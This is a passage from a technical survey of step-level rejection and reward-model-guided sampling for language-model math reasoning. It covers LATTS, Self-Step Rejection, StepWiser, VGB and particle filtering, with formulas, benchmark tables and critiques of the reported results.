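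Uscidda and colleagues describe the filtered distribution as the best compromise between a high average score and staying close to the generator, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Strictly, that compromise would multiply each draft's probability by $e^{r}$, which is at most about 2.7 times as large for one draft as for another. Multiplying by $r$ is the best compromise for the average *logarithm* of the score. The difference matters for bad drafts, because multiplying by $r$ almost rules out a draft with a score near zero.

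The rule generates more drafts at steps where drafts score badly, without a separate estimate of difficulty. But it can't distinguish a hard step from one where the scorer wrongly gives drafts low scores. If sound drafts score 0.1 on average, the program generates about ten of them for each one it keeps.

In one of Uscidda and colleagues' runs of the threshold version, a small Llama model had to find $f(-2)+f(-1)+f(0)$ for $f(x) = (3x-2)/(x-2)$, which means adding 2, 5/3 and 1. Its first five steps all scored above 0.96. Its first draft of the sixth step gave the sum as 12/3 and scored 0.11. The second draft repeated the error, simplified the result to 4 and scored 0.06. The third gave the correct sum, 14/3, and passed with a score of 0.95.

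As in that run, a new draft can repeat the old mistake. *Thought Branches* (2025), a study of how ideas persist in written reasoning, offers a way to measure this. It resamples the text from a given sentence onward, finds the new sentence closest in meaning to the original, resamples again from there, and counts the rounds until no close match appears. An idea that lasts many rounds will be hard to remove by rejection.

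### When every draft fails

LATTS allows 32 trials per step. If drafts score 0.47 on average, it almost never reaches that limit. If they score 0.05, it does so 19% of the time ($0.95^{32}$). The program then has four options:

- stop and return "I don't know";
- accept the rejected draft with the highest score;
- delete the previous step as well and redo it;
- start again from the bare problem.

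Uscidda and colleagues compared these options on MATH500 with a threshold of 0.99. Going back a step was more accurate than restarting and used fewer tokens. Stopping and taking the best draft both used less compute but were less accurate. This ordering makes sense if a long run of failures often means that the error is in an earlier step, which redrawing the current step can't fix.

### Results with small models

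The main tests used Llama-3.2 models with one and three billion parameters as generators and the Qwen team's 7B process reward model (PRM) as the scorer. The program generated up to 32 complete solutions per problem and chose an answer by a vote weighted by the score of each solution's final step. The strongest competing method was beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps those with the highest scores.

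On MATH500, the 1B model with LATTS matched beam search's best accuracy using about a fiftieth of the tokens. With 32 solutions and random acceptance, the 1B model matched a single pass by Llama-3.1-405B and beat Llama-3.1-70B by 5.1 points. The 3B model beat the 405B model by 4.6 points and GPT-4o by 1.6.

On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, the 3B model did best with the strict threshold at every budget, unlike on MATH500. When it generated many solutions, it matched the 405B model. Uscidda and colleagues suggest that on harder problems, a looser threshold accepts small errors that make the answer wrong.

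The token counts exclude the 7B scorer, which the strict version called about 20 times per problem on MATH500, compared with about 80 for beam search. LATTS also beat the other methods when a prompted Llama-3.1-70B replaced the PRM, though its accuracy was slightly lower than with the PRM. A developer who can run the 70B model could ask it for the answer directly, so the result is more interesting for subjects without a trained PRM than for saving money.

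### Measuring the harm a step does

LATTS uses the scorer's number without checking its accuracy. Xiong and colleagues start instead from recoverability, the chance of still reaching a correct answer. Rejection helps only if the accepted drafts have higher average recoverability than random drafts from the same prefix.

The obvious way to grade a step is to estimate recoverability from continuations just before and just after it. But these estimates are noisy. To detect a difference $\delta$ between two success rates near $\mu$ with 80% power, a researcher needs about

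$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\mu(1-\mu)}{\delta^2}$$

continuations from each point. In the solution that Xiong and colleagues examined most closely, the average step lowered recoverability by about 0.05. With $\mu = 0.5$, detecting such a change takes roughly 1,600 continuations before the step and 1,600 after it. With 16 at each point, only a change of about 0.5 would show up reliably. Across the five test sets, 16 continuations resolved just 2.3% to 24.0% of the changes between neighbouring steps, depending on the generator.

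The total fall in recoverability over that one solution, 0.70, is much easier to detect. But a decline over a whole solution doesn't prove that redrawing would help, since all the drafts from a prefix could be equally bad. Xiong and colleagues therefore compared 27 drafts from one prefix, sampling 16 continuations of each. The median recoverability was 0.938, and only two drafts were at 0.5 or below. Across the test sets, between 6.0% and 11.5% of drafts were significantly worse than the best draft from the same prefix. Most redraws would replace one good step with another, so the gain has to come from rejecting the few bad ones.

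### Training a generator to reject its own steps

Self-Step Rejection, a method by Xiong and colleagues, uses the same model to generate and verify drafts. They add a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights, and leave the original weights unchanged. The adapter is off while the model generates a draft and on while it scores one. To score a draft, the model takes the problem, the prefix and the draft as input. The score is the probability of a plus sign relative to a minus sign at a marker placed after the draft.

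A step here is up to 2,048 tokens long, perhaps 1,500 words, so it can hold dozens of LATTS's paragraphs. The training labels come from the first clear drop in recoverability:

1. The generator attempts a problem many times to give its starting success rate. The program sets a barrier at 70% of that rate. For a problem with a rate of 80%, the barrier is 56%.
2. The program goes through a sampled solution and estimates recoverability after each step, using 8 continuations and up to 16 if the result is too close to call.
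3. A step that leaves recoverability clearly above the barrier gets the label "accept". The first step that leaves it clearly below gets "reject", and labelling stops there. The program leaves out steps that are still unclear after 16 continuations.

"Clearly" means by more than one standard error, a loose standard, so a fair number of the labels are probably wrong. The method also attributes the failure to the step where recoverability crosses the threshold, even if earlier steps caused most of the drop.

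Stopping at the first drop matters because later steps also have low recoverability, even though they didn't cause it. When Xiong and colleagues labelled every step below the barrier as bad, Qwen3-14B's average accuracy fell from 64.6% to 57.1%, and its token use rose from 1.21 to 1.62 times that of a single pass. The model had presumably learned to reject sound steps in solutions that were already damaged.

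A scorer could also fit the labels by learning that hard problems and late steps tend to end badly. To prevent this, the generator writes several drafts from the same prefix near the drop, and training adds a penalty for each pair of an acceptable draft and a bad one:

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(z_a-z_r)}\right).$$

Here $z_a$ and $z_r$ are the model's raw scores for the acceptable and the bad draft. Both drafts share the same problem and prefix, so any difference between their scores must come from the text of the step. Without this penalty, accuracy was 58.5%.

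In the last stage of training, the model makes eight complete attempts at each problem with some randomness in its decisions to accept or reject. Training reinforces the decisions from attempts that did better than the average of the eight. Skipping this stage gave 60.0%.

When answering a problem, the program accepts any draft that scores above a fixed threshold. It generates up to eight drafts per step, and if none passes, it keeps the one with the highest score. After 12 rejections in a solution, it accepts every later draft. With Qwen3-14B, it rejected 21.0% of drafts. It reached the limit of eight drafts on 0.4% of steps and the limit of 12 rejections on 3.0% of problems, so these limits rarely affected the result.

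A problem from AIME 2025 shows what the model rejects. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of three rows and nine columns so that each row and each 3×3 block contains the digits 1 to 9. The model rejected Qwen3-14B's first draft of the second step, which wrongly treated the columns of each block as a further restriction. It later rejected a draft that set up the count as a matching problem but never obtained a number. That draft contained no stated error, but failing to make progress also lowers the chance of finishing within the token limit.

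### Results on three reasoning models

Xiong and colleagues tested the method on competition mathematics with three reasoning models. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged with equal weight over five problem sets. Token use is for Self-Step Rejection, relative to a single pass.

| Generator | Single pass | Self-Step Rejection | Errors removed | Token use | Random rejection | LATTS | Vote over eight |
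|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5 | 64.6 | 22% | 1.21 | 54.5 | 56.2 | 62.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1 | 30.5 | 7% | 1.40 | 20.9 | 24.8 | 30.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7 | 66.8 | 23% | 1.28 | 60.3 | 56.3 | 70.6 |

Self-Step Rejection gained between 5.4 and 10.1 points. On two of the models, it did slightly better than voting over eight solutions and used about a sixth of the tokens. On gpt-oss-20b, voting was clearly better and removed 32% of the errors.

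Random rejection replaces drafts with others from the same distribution without looking at them, so it should leave accuracy unchanged. The measured changes were 0, −4.2 and +3.6 points, which gives a rough idea of how much these averages can vary by chance. LATTS had no detectable effect, with changes of +1.7, −0.3 and −0.4 points. Redrawing steps in which the generator had low confidence changed accuracy by +3.7, −2.2 and +2.6 points, roughly within the same range as random rejection.

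The averages are noisy because the test sets are small. The five sets have 293 problems in total, and three of them have only 30, 30 and 33. One more correct answer on AIME 2025 raises the five-set average by 0.67 points.

The controls may rest on even fewer problems. Xiong and colleagues say all the results are averages over three runs, but every score for LATTS and random rejection on the two 100-problem sets is a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 86.7%, 23.3% and 16.7%. That pattern would result from one run on 30 of the 100 problems, but almost certainly not from three runs on all 100. The single-pass scores also seem to come from one run.

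The two gains of 10.1 points are well outside the range of the random control. The 5.4-point gain on R1-Distill-Llama-8B is less certain, but Self-Step Rejection beat a single pass in all 15 combinations of model and problem set, which would be very unlikely if the method had no effect.

Rejecting more drafts helped only up to a point. On Qwen3-14B, raising the target rejection rate from 7.5% to 17.8% increased accuracy from 60.3% to 64.6%. Raising it again to 30% used 13% more tokens and increased accuracy only to 64.7%. This fits the finding that only a small share of drafts are much worse than the rest.

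### Why LATTS did so little here

In the original LATTS tests, a scorer with 7 billion parameters guided generators with 1 and 3 billion, so the scorer was probably better at mathematics than the model it was correcting. Xiong and colleagues' generators have 8 to 20 billion parameters and write long reasoning before they answer. The amount of computation also differed. Uscidda and colleagues' best results combined up to 32 solutions per problem, whereas in the later comparison LATTS increased token use by only 11% to 14%, so it rejected few drafts.

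The scorer seems to be a large part of the problem. When Xiong and colleagues used a PRM from the Qwen team to choose among eight finished solutions, accuracy changed by +0.1, −0.9 and +1.4 points. Using an outcome reward model to choose among eight raised accuracy by 6.8, 7.4 and 11.0 points. If a PRM can't pick out the better of a reasoning model's finished solutions, it is unlikely to do well on unfinished ones.

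Step labels based on whether a model's continuations reach the right answer are much less informative when the model can recover from wrong steps. *Athena* (2025) describes an attempt to label steps by having a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 complete the solutions. More than 98% of the steps were labeled correct, because the model usually reached the right answer even after a wrong step.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that guiding a search with a PRM was no more accurate than best-of-*n* and took more computation. The PRM also became less reliable as solutions got longer. Greedy methods, which depend on the PRM being accurate at every step, did significantly worse than best-of-*n*. One of the best search methods used only the scores of finished solutions.

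Step length may matter as much as the scorer. With steps of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, Self-Step Rejection raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 54.5% to about 64%. With steps of 256 and 512 tokens, accuracy was only 54.7% and 54.4%. The limit of 12 rejections can't fully explain the missing gain, because a solution cut into 512-token steps would need about seven at the target rate. A short step probably changes recoverability too little for the model to judge it.

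Paragraphs are even shorter. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that most open reasoning models write more than 150 paragraphs per solution, of about 30 tokens each. If the LATTS comparison kept paragraph-sized steps, that alone might explain its poor results.

A scorer can also look accurate in a standard test and be useless for rejection. Suppose half the drafts come from an easy problem, where 90% lead to a correct answer, and half from a hard one, where 20% do. A scorer gives every draft 0.8 on the easy problem and 0.3 on the hard one. Researchers often summarise a scorer by the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, counting ties as half. For this scorer, that chance is 85% across both problems but only 50% within either one, because all drafts on the same problem get the same score.

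With a threshold of 0.5, this scorer would accept every draft on the easy problem and reject every draft on the hard one until the trials ran out, without improving the results on either. Xiong and colleagues found that scorers that separated drafts well across problems could do much worse on drafts from the same prefix, so they used pairwise training. Drafts that Self-Step Rejection accepted had recoverability 0.121 above the average for drafts from the same prefix.

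### A judge that writes before it rejects

StepWiser, by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, uses a judge that writes an analysis of each step before giving its verdict. They first trained the generator to divide its reasoning into steps with one purpose each, such as setting up an equation or doing a calculation. This reduced the number of steps per solution from about ten to between six and seven. They then trained the judge by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict matched a label based on 16 continuations.

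Besides hard labels, they tried two kinds of label that compare the success rates before and after a step. One divides the rate after the step by the rate before it and marks the step as bad if the ratio is at or below a cut-off (0.7 for the larger model).

During generation, the program deletes a step that the judge rejects and has the generator try again, up to five times. The table gives average accuracy on MATH500 and 1,000 other mathematics problems, using the ratio-based labels. Token use includes rejected steps but not the judge's analyses.

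| Generator and judge | No rejection | With StepWiser | Errors removed | Token use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.2 | 36.9 | 8% | 2.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 63.3 | 14% | 1.56 |

The judge may generate up to 3,096 tokens about each step, while a whole accepted solution is only 600 to 650 tokens long. The actual compute could therefore be several times the figure in the table. Self-Step Rejection gets its verdict from a single token position, without generating any text.

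This experiment also tests whether skill at finding errors matters more for step rejection than for best-of-*n*. With one of the other label types, the 7B judge scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 39.7 for a classifier trained on the same labels. Filtering a generator's steps with the classifier raised accuracy by 4.1 points over no rejection, to 61.5%. With the same generator, the judge reached 63.2%, only 1.7 points higher, although it was much better at locating errors.

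Individual ratio labels are noisy, which is consistent with Xiong and colleagues' finding that 16 continuations can't resolve the effect of a single step. If the generator solves a problem half the time and a step changes nothing, the estimated ratio still falls to 0.7 or below in about 17% of cases, and the step is labelled bad. But random errors partly cancel out over a large training set, and the team labelled about 3.5 million steps for the smaller model. Each solution also had only six or seven steps, so each step had more effect on the outcome. Self-Step Rejection had only 1,004 training problems and much longer solutions, so it needed cleaner labels.

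Producing the labels for the 7B model took about 14 days on eight A100 processors. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues did not test reasoning models because they lacked the computing resources.

### Rewriting only the part after the score drops

A program can let drafts run further instead of judging each step immediately, then find where they went wrong and rewrite only from that point. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), the generator does this itself. It marks the end of each thought as it writes, identifies the faulty thought by number, and resumes from the thoughts before it.

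Pu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Regenerative Decoding*, use a reward model to decide where to cut a draft and rewrite it. Their program writes a batch of drafts and ranks them by score. It keeps roughly the top half, discards the bottom 30%, and partly rewrites the rest. For each draft it rewrites, it checks the score at regular intervals, finds the first interval over which the score fell, and deletes everything after the start of that interval. The generator then writes a new ending at a higher temperature, which makes its choices more varied. The program keeps the new version if it ranks in the top half.

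Pu and colleagues prove that this needs fewer starting drafts than plain rejection to obtain an acceptable one. Let $p_H$ be the share of drafts in the top group, $p_M$ the share in the middle, and $\rho$ the chance that a rewrite moves a middle draft to the top. The number of drafts falls by a factor of

$$1+\frac{\rho\,p_M}{p_H}.$$

On 50 MATH500 problems, every rewrite counted as successful, and the factor was 1.28 with batches of 10 and 1.36 with batches of 30. These figures are little evidence about errors, because "acceptable" means that the reward model ranked a draft in the top half, not that the draft was correct. The cut-offs also largely determine the result. If half the drafts are in the top group, a fifth are in the middle and every rewrite succeeds, the factor is 1.40 on any set of problems. The formula also leaves out the tokens spent on rewriting.

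With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, the method solved 54.4% of problems with batches of ten and 64.0% with batches of 100. Pu and colleagues report accuracy comparable to best-of-*n* with far fewer tokens, although best-of-*n* could reach higher accuracy with a large budget. They limited solutions to 500 tokens. The StepWiser generators averaged about 610 tokens on the same problems, so the limit probably cut off many solutions and lowered accuracy.

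One of their tests suggests that rewriting contributed very little. Setting both cut-offs to the middle of the ranking leaves no drafts to rewrite, so the program can only keep or discard each draft. This version solved 54.0% of the problems using 1,973 tokens per problem, compared with 54.4% and 2,166 tokens with rewriting. Most of the saving over best-of-*n* therefore seems to come from abandoning weak drafts early.

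In a direct comparison with batches of ten, rewriting raised the reward model's average score for the best draft from 17.34 to 17.70. Pu and colleagues warn that rewriting gives the reward model's biases more influence than best-of-*n* does. Best-of-*n* only selects from texts that the generator would have written anyway, whereas repeated rewriting pushes the text towards whatever the reward model scores highly, such as a certain length or an assertive tone.

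On GPQA's science questions, where the reward model was noisier, ranking each rewritten draft against the whole batch gave 29.7% accuracy. Keeping a rewrite only if it scored higher than its earlier version gave 32.4%. The small model still did poorly under both rules, since guessing among the four options would give 25%.

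## How scoring errors build up over long reasoning

Filtering every step can take exponentially less compute than filtering whole answers if the scores are exact. But small scoring errors can accumulate as the solution gets longer.

### What exact step scores would save

Suppose each step of a solution is right half the time, and the generator never recovers from a wrong one. A 20-step solution is then entirely right about once in a million attempts ($2^{20}$ is 1,048,576), so a program that filters whole answers needs about a million drafts on average, even with a perfect check. If the program can instead check each step perfectly before generating the next, it needs an average of two drafts per step, or 40 single-step drafts in total.

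Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) generalize this comparison in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. When answers are either right or wrong, their target distribution contains only correct solutions, in the same relative proportions as the generator produces them. The computation needed to filter whole answers grows with *sequence-level coverage*, the largest ratio of a complete solution's probability under the target to its probability under the generator. The computation needed to filter steps grows with the number of steps times *step-level coverage*, the largest such ratio for a single step. In the example, sequence-level coverage is about a million and step-level coverage is 2.

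The saving requires a score $V(x)$ equal to the recoverability of the prefix $x$. The program then picks the next step $s$ with probability

$$\frac{p(s\mid x)\,V(x,s)}{V(x)},$$

where $p(s\mid x)$ is the generator's probability. LATTS's random acceptance does this if its scores equal recoverability. When the program multiplies these fractions over a whole solution, each $V$ in a numerator cancels the one in the next denominator. Only the generator's probability for the solution, its final score and a constant remain, which is exactly the target.

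With estimated scores $\hat V$, the denominator becomes the average score of the possible next steps, and this may differ from the score of the prefix. Each step then leaves behind a factor of

$$\frac{\hat V(x)}{\mathbb{E}_s[\hat V(x,s)]}.$$

Over a long solution, these factors multiply. If the scores are consistent, meaning that each prefix's score is exactly the average of its continuations' scores, every factor equals 1 and the errors don't grow with length. Training a scorer on separate labels for each step does not enforce this consistency.

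### Two small errors with large effects

Rohatgi and colleagues give two examples of how step filtering can fail. In the first, a generator writes strings of letters, choosing "a", "b" or "c" with equal probability, and a string is acceptable if it contains no "c". The scorer correctly gives zero to any string with a "c", but it gives slightly too high a score to prefixes that end in "a". If those scores are 10% too high, step filtering picks "a" 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

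In a string of 100 letters, this raises the expected number of a's from 50 to 52.4, which is well within random variation. In 10,000 letters, it raises the number from 5,000 to 5,238, an increase of nearly five standard deviations. *Total variation distance* measures the gap between two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. Here it is about 0.19 for 100 letters and 0.98 for 10,000. In general, this distance grows at least in proportion to the bias times the square root of the length, until it nears its maximum.

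Every string in this example is still acceptable, so the bias changes how often each one appears without causing errors. In real reasoning, a slight preference for one phrase or tactic would lower accuracy only if the preferred choices led to more mistakes.

In the second example, the generator writes zeros and ones with equal probability, and the target has ones 73% of the time. The scorer gives each prefix the correct score for the prefix one digit shorter. These scores are never wrong by more than a factor of two, but they are the same whether the latest digit is 0 or 1. Step filtering therefore has no effect, and half the digits are still zeros.

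A scorer that detects a mistake only from its consequences has the same problem. In the cookie example, it might accept "80 cookies" and reject only the next step, "80 ÷ 16 = 5", and redrawing that step would leave the mistaken 80 in place.

### A random walk that can delete steps

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, VGB, lets the program go back at any time. LATTS also goes back a step in one of its versions, but only after a long run of rejections. VGB chooses at random between two kinds of move from the current prefix $x$:

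- add a next step $s$, with weight $p(s\mid x)\,\hat V(x,s)$;
- delete the latest step, with weight $\hat V(x)$.

Suppose the current prefix scores 0.5 and the generator has two possible next steps. It writes the first 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time, and adding them would give scores of 0.3 and 0.8. The weights for adding these steps are 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the weight for deleting the latest step is 0.5, so the program deletes half the time. If both next steps scored only 0.1, it would delete 83% of the time. The program therefore tends to delete a bad step that the scorer missed at first, once the step's continuations score badly.

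Deleting steps also keeps the final distribution right. In the long run, the walk moves from any prefix to a longer one $x'$ as often as it moves back, with a frequency proportional to $P(x')\,\hat V(x')$, where $P(x')$ is the generator's probability of writing $x'$. The walk can reach or leave a finished solution only through the prefix one step shorter, so how often it visits that solution depends on the solution's final score and the generator's probability of writing it, but not on the scores along the way. If an exact check supplies the final score, the walk never ends in a wrong solution, and it finds correct ones in the same proportions as the generator writes them.

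Errors in the intermediate scores then only slow the walk down. If every intermediate score is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value, the walk needs on the order of $T^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ moves for $T$ steps, ignoring logarithms. The factor of $T^2$ arises because the walk goes backwards about as often as forwards. The walk may stop at an unfinished solution, and repeating it until it finishes raises the number of moves to the order of $T^3$, although a modified version avoids this increase.

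Without an exact final check, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a much weaker guarantee. For all but a share $\delta$ of the target, VGB makes a solution at most $48T(1+\varepsilon)^2/\delta$ times less likely than it should be. With ten steps ($T = 10$), $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, that factor is 19,200.

### What the experiments with deletion tested

Most of the experiments used small artificial tasks. On the three-letter task with a trained scorer, VGB stayed closer to the target than step filtering, and its advantage grew with length. On a second task, the researchers made the correct score very hard to learn at many positions but easy at others, so useful scores tended to come late. VGB found acceptable outputs faster than step filtering, and its advantage again grew with length.

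A third task used a small language model trained to write balanced brackets. The researchers gave it openings made only of a bracket type that was rare in its training data. They compared VGB with best-of-*n* and rejection sampling applied to blocks of 1 to 16 tokens. No setting of either method beat VGB on both accuracy and the variety of correct outputs.

In another experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, with an exact check at the end. Both VGB and step filtering produced valid tests, but VGB's error in the distribution of test lengths was 24% lower. The two methods were about equal in the types of object they tested and the number of distinct tests. When the same model had to write sentences without the letter e, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent.

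These results support the claim that deleting steps corrects a distorted mix of outputs, but Rohatgi and colleagues did not test whether it reduces errors in mathematics or other long reasoning. VGB also usually used more computation than the simpler methods. The researchers stopped the walk at the first finished solution, which is faster but removes the guarantee that outputs follow the right distribution.

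### Keeping many partial solutions

Deleting and rewriting steps one at a time is slow. *Particle filtering*, also called sequential Monte Carlo, works on many partial solutions, or particles, in parallel. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, use this procedure:

1. The generator adds one step to each of $N$ partial solutions.
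2. A process reward model (PRM) scores each of them.
3. The program draws $N$ times from the set at random, favouring high scores and allowing repeats.
4. The generator continues from the solutions drawn, and the process repeats until all are finished.

The program then returns the finished solution with the highest score. In the third step, it picks solution $i$ with probability

$$w_i=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}},$$

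where $r_i$ is its score. If four solutions have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the best gets 1.6 copies on average, and the worst disappears 66% of the time. Beam search would always drop the worst, even if its score was only slightly lower. Because the copies can share stored computation, the generator does about as much work as it would to write $N$ complete solutions.

Puri and colleagues tested this on MATH500 with a budget of 64 solutions and the Qwen team's 7B PRM. The table shows accuracy in percent. Weighted best-of-*n* adds up the scores of solutions that share an answer. The last column compares particle filtering with weighted best-of-*n*.

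| Generator | Single pass | Weighted best-of-64 | Parallel beam search | Particle filtering | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 59.6 | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 59.0 | 65.7 | 74.4 | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 85.4 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 87.0 | 16% |

Particle filtering also needed fewer solutions than beam search. With eight solutions, it matched beam search with 32 on the smaller Llama model and with 128 on the larger one. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it solved one to three more than weighted best-of-64, a difference too small to be strong evidence that it works better.

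In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran particle filtering and best-of-32 a hundred times on each MATH500 problem with a small Qwen2.5 generator. Particle filtering was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems, and its gains were not confined to a few.

The size of particle filtering's advantage is less certain. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on 128 MATH500 problems with two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*. Particle filtering solved only three more problems than best-of-*n* with each model, and three fewer than beam search with the smaller model. It beat majority voting, which Puri and colleagues had left out, by about five or six points.

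### When all the copies come from one draft

Copying partial solutions reduces their variety. If one of eight partial solutions has a 90% chance of being picked on each of eight draws, it fills 7.2 of the eight places on average. If that solution contains an undetected mistake, most of the later computation goes into continuing from the mistake.

Some variety disappears even when all the scores are equal. With eight partial solutions and independent draws, each has a 34% chance of not being copied. After about a dozen rounds on average, all eight descend from the same draft. Giannone and colleagues avoid this with *systematic resampling*, which spaces the draws evenly and keeps every solution when the scores are equal.

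This doesn't help when the scorer is overconfident early on. On MATH500, Giannone and colleagues found that PRM scores after 1,000 tokens were higher than the chance of a correct final answer. Overrating all the drafts equally would do little harm, because the program uses the scores only to compare them. The harm comes when drafts get very different scores while their real chances of reaching a correct answer are still similar.

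They measure variety by the *effective sample size*,

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $N$, the number of solutions, when all the probabilities are equal, and 1 when a single solution has all the probability. If one of eight solutions has 90% of the probability and the other seven share the rest equally, it is 1.2. Runs with a higher effective sample size were more accurate on AIME 2025. This may be partly because those runs were on easier problems, where many drafts deserve good scores.

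Their method, entropic particle filtering, flattens the probabilities when variety falls. In the first half of a solution, whenever the effective sample size is at most half of $N$, the program divides the scores by a temperature of

$$\frac{N}{\text{ESS}}\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right),$$

where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total. A fifth of the way through the 90% example, the temperature is 5.2, which reduces the leading solution's probability from 90% to 24%. The scores must be on a wider scale than 0 to 1 for this to matter. Scores between 0 and 1 could never lower the effective sample size below 79% of $N$ under the formula for $w_i$, so the program presumably converts them first, perhaps to log-odds.

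Giannone and colleagues tested four small Qwen models on AIME 2024 and 2025 with budgets of 2 to 32 partial solutions, averaging five runs. They average the results across budgets in three ways, giving more weight to small budgets, equal weight to all, or more weight to large ones. The table shows results averaged over the eight combinations of model and competition.

| Budgets with most weight | Ordinary particle filtering (%) | Entropic version (%) | Entropic version higher |
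|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 13.4 | 13.7 | 4 of 8 |
| Equal weight | 15.3 | 17.5 | 6 of 8 |
| Large | 17.6 | 21.4 | 8 of 8 |

According to the paper, the method helps most with small budgets, but these figures show the opposite. With equal weights, the method removed about 3% of the errors left by ordinary particle filtering. The claimed improvement of up to 50% is relative to a low starting accuracy.

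A second addition addresses scores that arrive late. Before copying, the generator writes one extra step for each partial solution, and the PRM scores that step. The program then multiplies the solution's probability by this score and discards the extra step. On the two Qwen3 models, this raised average accuracy from 18.9% to 20.4%.

The best single result was with Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2025, with reasoning mode off and up to 12,000 tokens per solution. The entropic version scored 38.9%, ordinary particle filtering 26.6% and best-of-*n* 28.8%. The same model scored 35.5% in a single pass with reasoning mode on and a limit of 32,000 tokens, so it could achieve much of the gain without a scorer.

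### How consistent the scores have to be

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove how scoring errors affect the computation required. Their measure is the *Bellman error*, the inconsistency between a prefix's score and the average score one step later. It is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which every prefix satisfies

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\le\frac{\hat V(x)}{\mathbb{E}_s[\hat V(x,s)]}\le 1+\varepsilon.$$

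If a prefix scores 0.6 and its next steps average 0.5, the ratio of the two is 1.2, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.2. Step filtering leaves this same ratio at every step.

For step filtering along a single path, Zhu and Lu show that the total variation distance from the target distribution after $T$ steps is at most $2T\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the scoring error. Since this distance can never exceed 1, the bound is informative for a 100-step solution only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5%.

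Other methods can tolerate larger errors by using more computation, but the cost can be enormous. Any method that works for every scorer with Bellman error $\varepsilon$ needs computation of at least the order of

$$(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the expression is about 600 for 100 steps and $4\times10^{27}$ for 1,000. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, the expression stops growing with length. For example, it is always below 2 when $\varepsilon = 1/T$.

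Particle filtering can then reach the target at polynomial cost. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which a score can rise or fall in one step, and $\delta$ the acceptable distance from the target. Zhu and Lu prove that it is enough to have

$$N\ge\frac{L^6\,T\,(1+\varepsilon)^{6(T-1)}}{2\delta}$$

partial solutions. When $\varepsilon$ is of order $1/T$, the total computation is at most of order $L^6T^2/\delta$.

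The theorem explains how the computation needed grows with length, but it isn't useful for choosing $N$. With ten steps, $L=2$, and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.1, the formula gives about 550,000 partial solutions, whereas Puri and colleagues used 64. The theorem also requires scores that never reach zero, so it doesn't cover an exact check that gives wrong answers a score of 0. Golowich and colleagues prove a related bound that allows zeros and requires the scores to be accurate only on average.

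If the error at each step is of order $1/T$, the total inconsistency over a solution stays bounded as the solution gets longer. A scorer's first score could be three times too high and still meet this condition, as long as the excess shrank by the same factor at each step. Over ten steps, the Bellman error would be about 12% per step. If the whole correction came in one step, the error at that step would be 200%.

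The $1/T$ condition is not always necessary either, since VGB's guarantee requires only that scores stay within a fixed factor of true recoverability and that the final check is exact. The required computation grows exponentially when small inconsistencies accumulate in the same direction until the early scores are only weakly related to the final result.

### Whether real scorers are consistent enough

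The evidence on real PRMs is indirect, partly because, as Xiong and colleagues found, detecting small changes in recoverability takes so many continuations.

The simplest measure is how much the score changes from one step to the next. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, found an average difference of 0.281 for an ordinary PRM, including any reward for the step itself. They trained a PRM to bring each score closer to those of later steps, which lowered the difference to 0.174. The training raised best-of-*n* performance by up to 6.6% and tree-search performance by up to 23.7%. Even a perfect scorer would change its score after a decisive step, so neither difference is a Bellman error. Bellman error compares a score with the average over all possible next steps, which is harder to estimate.

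In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) compared PRM scores with the generator's chance of success from each prefix, estimated by sampling continuations. The scores tended to be too high, especially for weak generators and for AIME problems, which were harder than the PRM's training problems. In some settings, the generator almost never succeeded from a cluster of prefixes that scored near 1. A score of 0.95 where the true chance is 1% is off by a factor of 95, far beyond the small constant factors that would make VGB efficient. Some error is unavoidable, because the chance of success depends on the generator and the PRM's input doesn't identify the generator.

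Golowich and colleagues tested whether scoring errors predict how well particle filtering works. They had a small model write the opening of a story and distorted the scores by known amounts. Larger errors led to outputs further from the target, as the theory predicts.

The researchers used the Qwen team's PRM on ten MATH500 problems and varied how sharply its scores separated good drafts from bad ones. Larger scoring errors often went with higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove more of the wrong partial solutions, along with some correct approaches. That distorts the distribution of correct solutions, but a user needs only one. Particle filtering can therefore reduce errors even with PRMs that fall well short of the theory's conditions.

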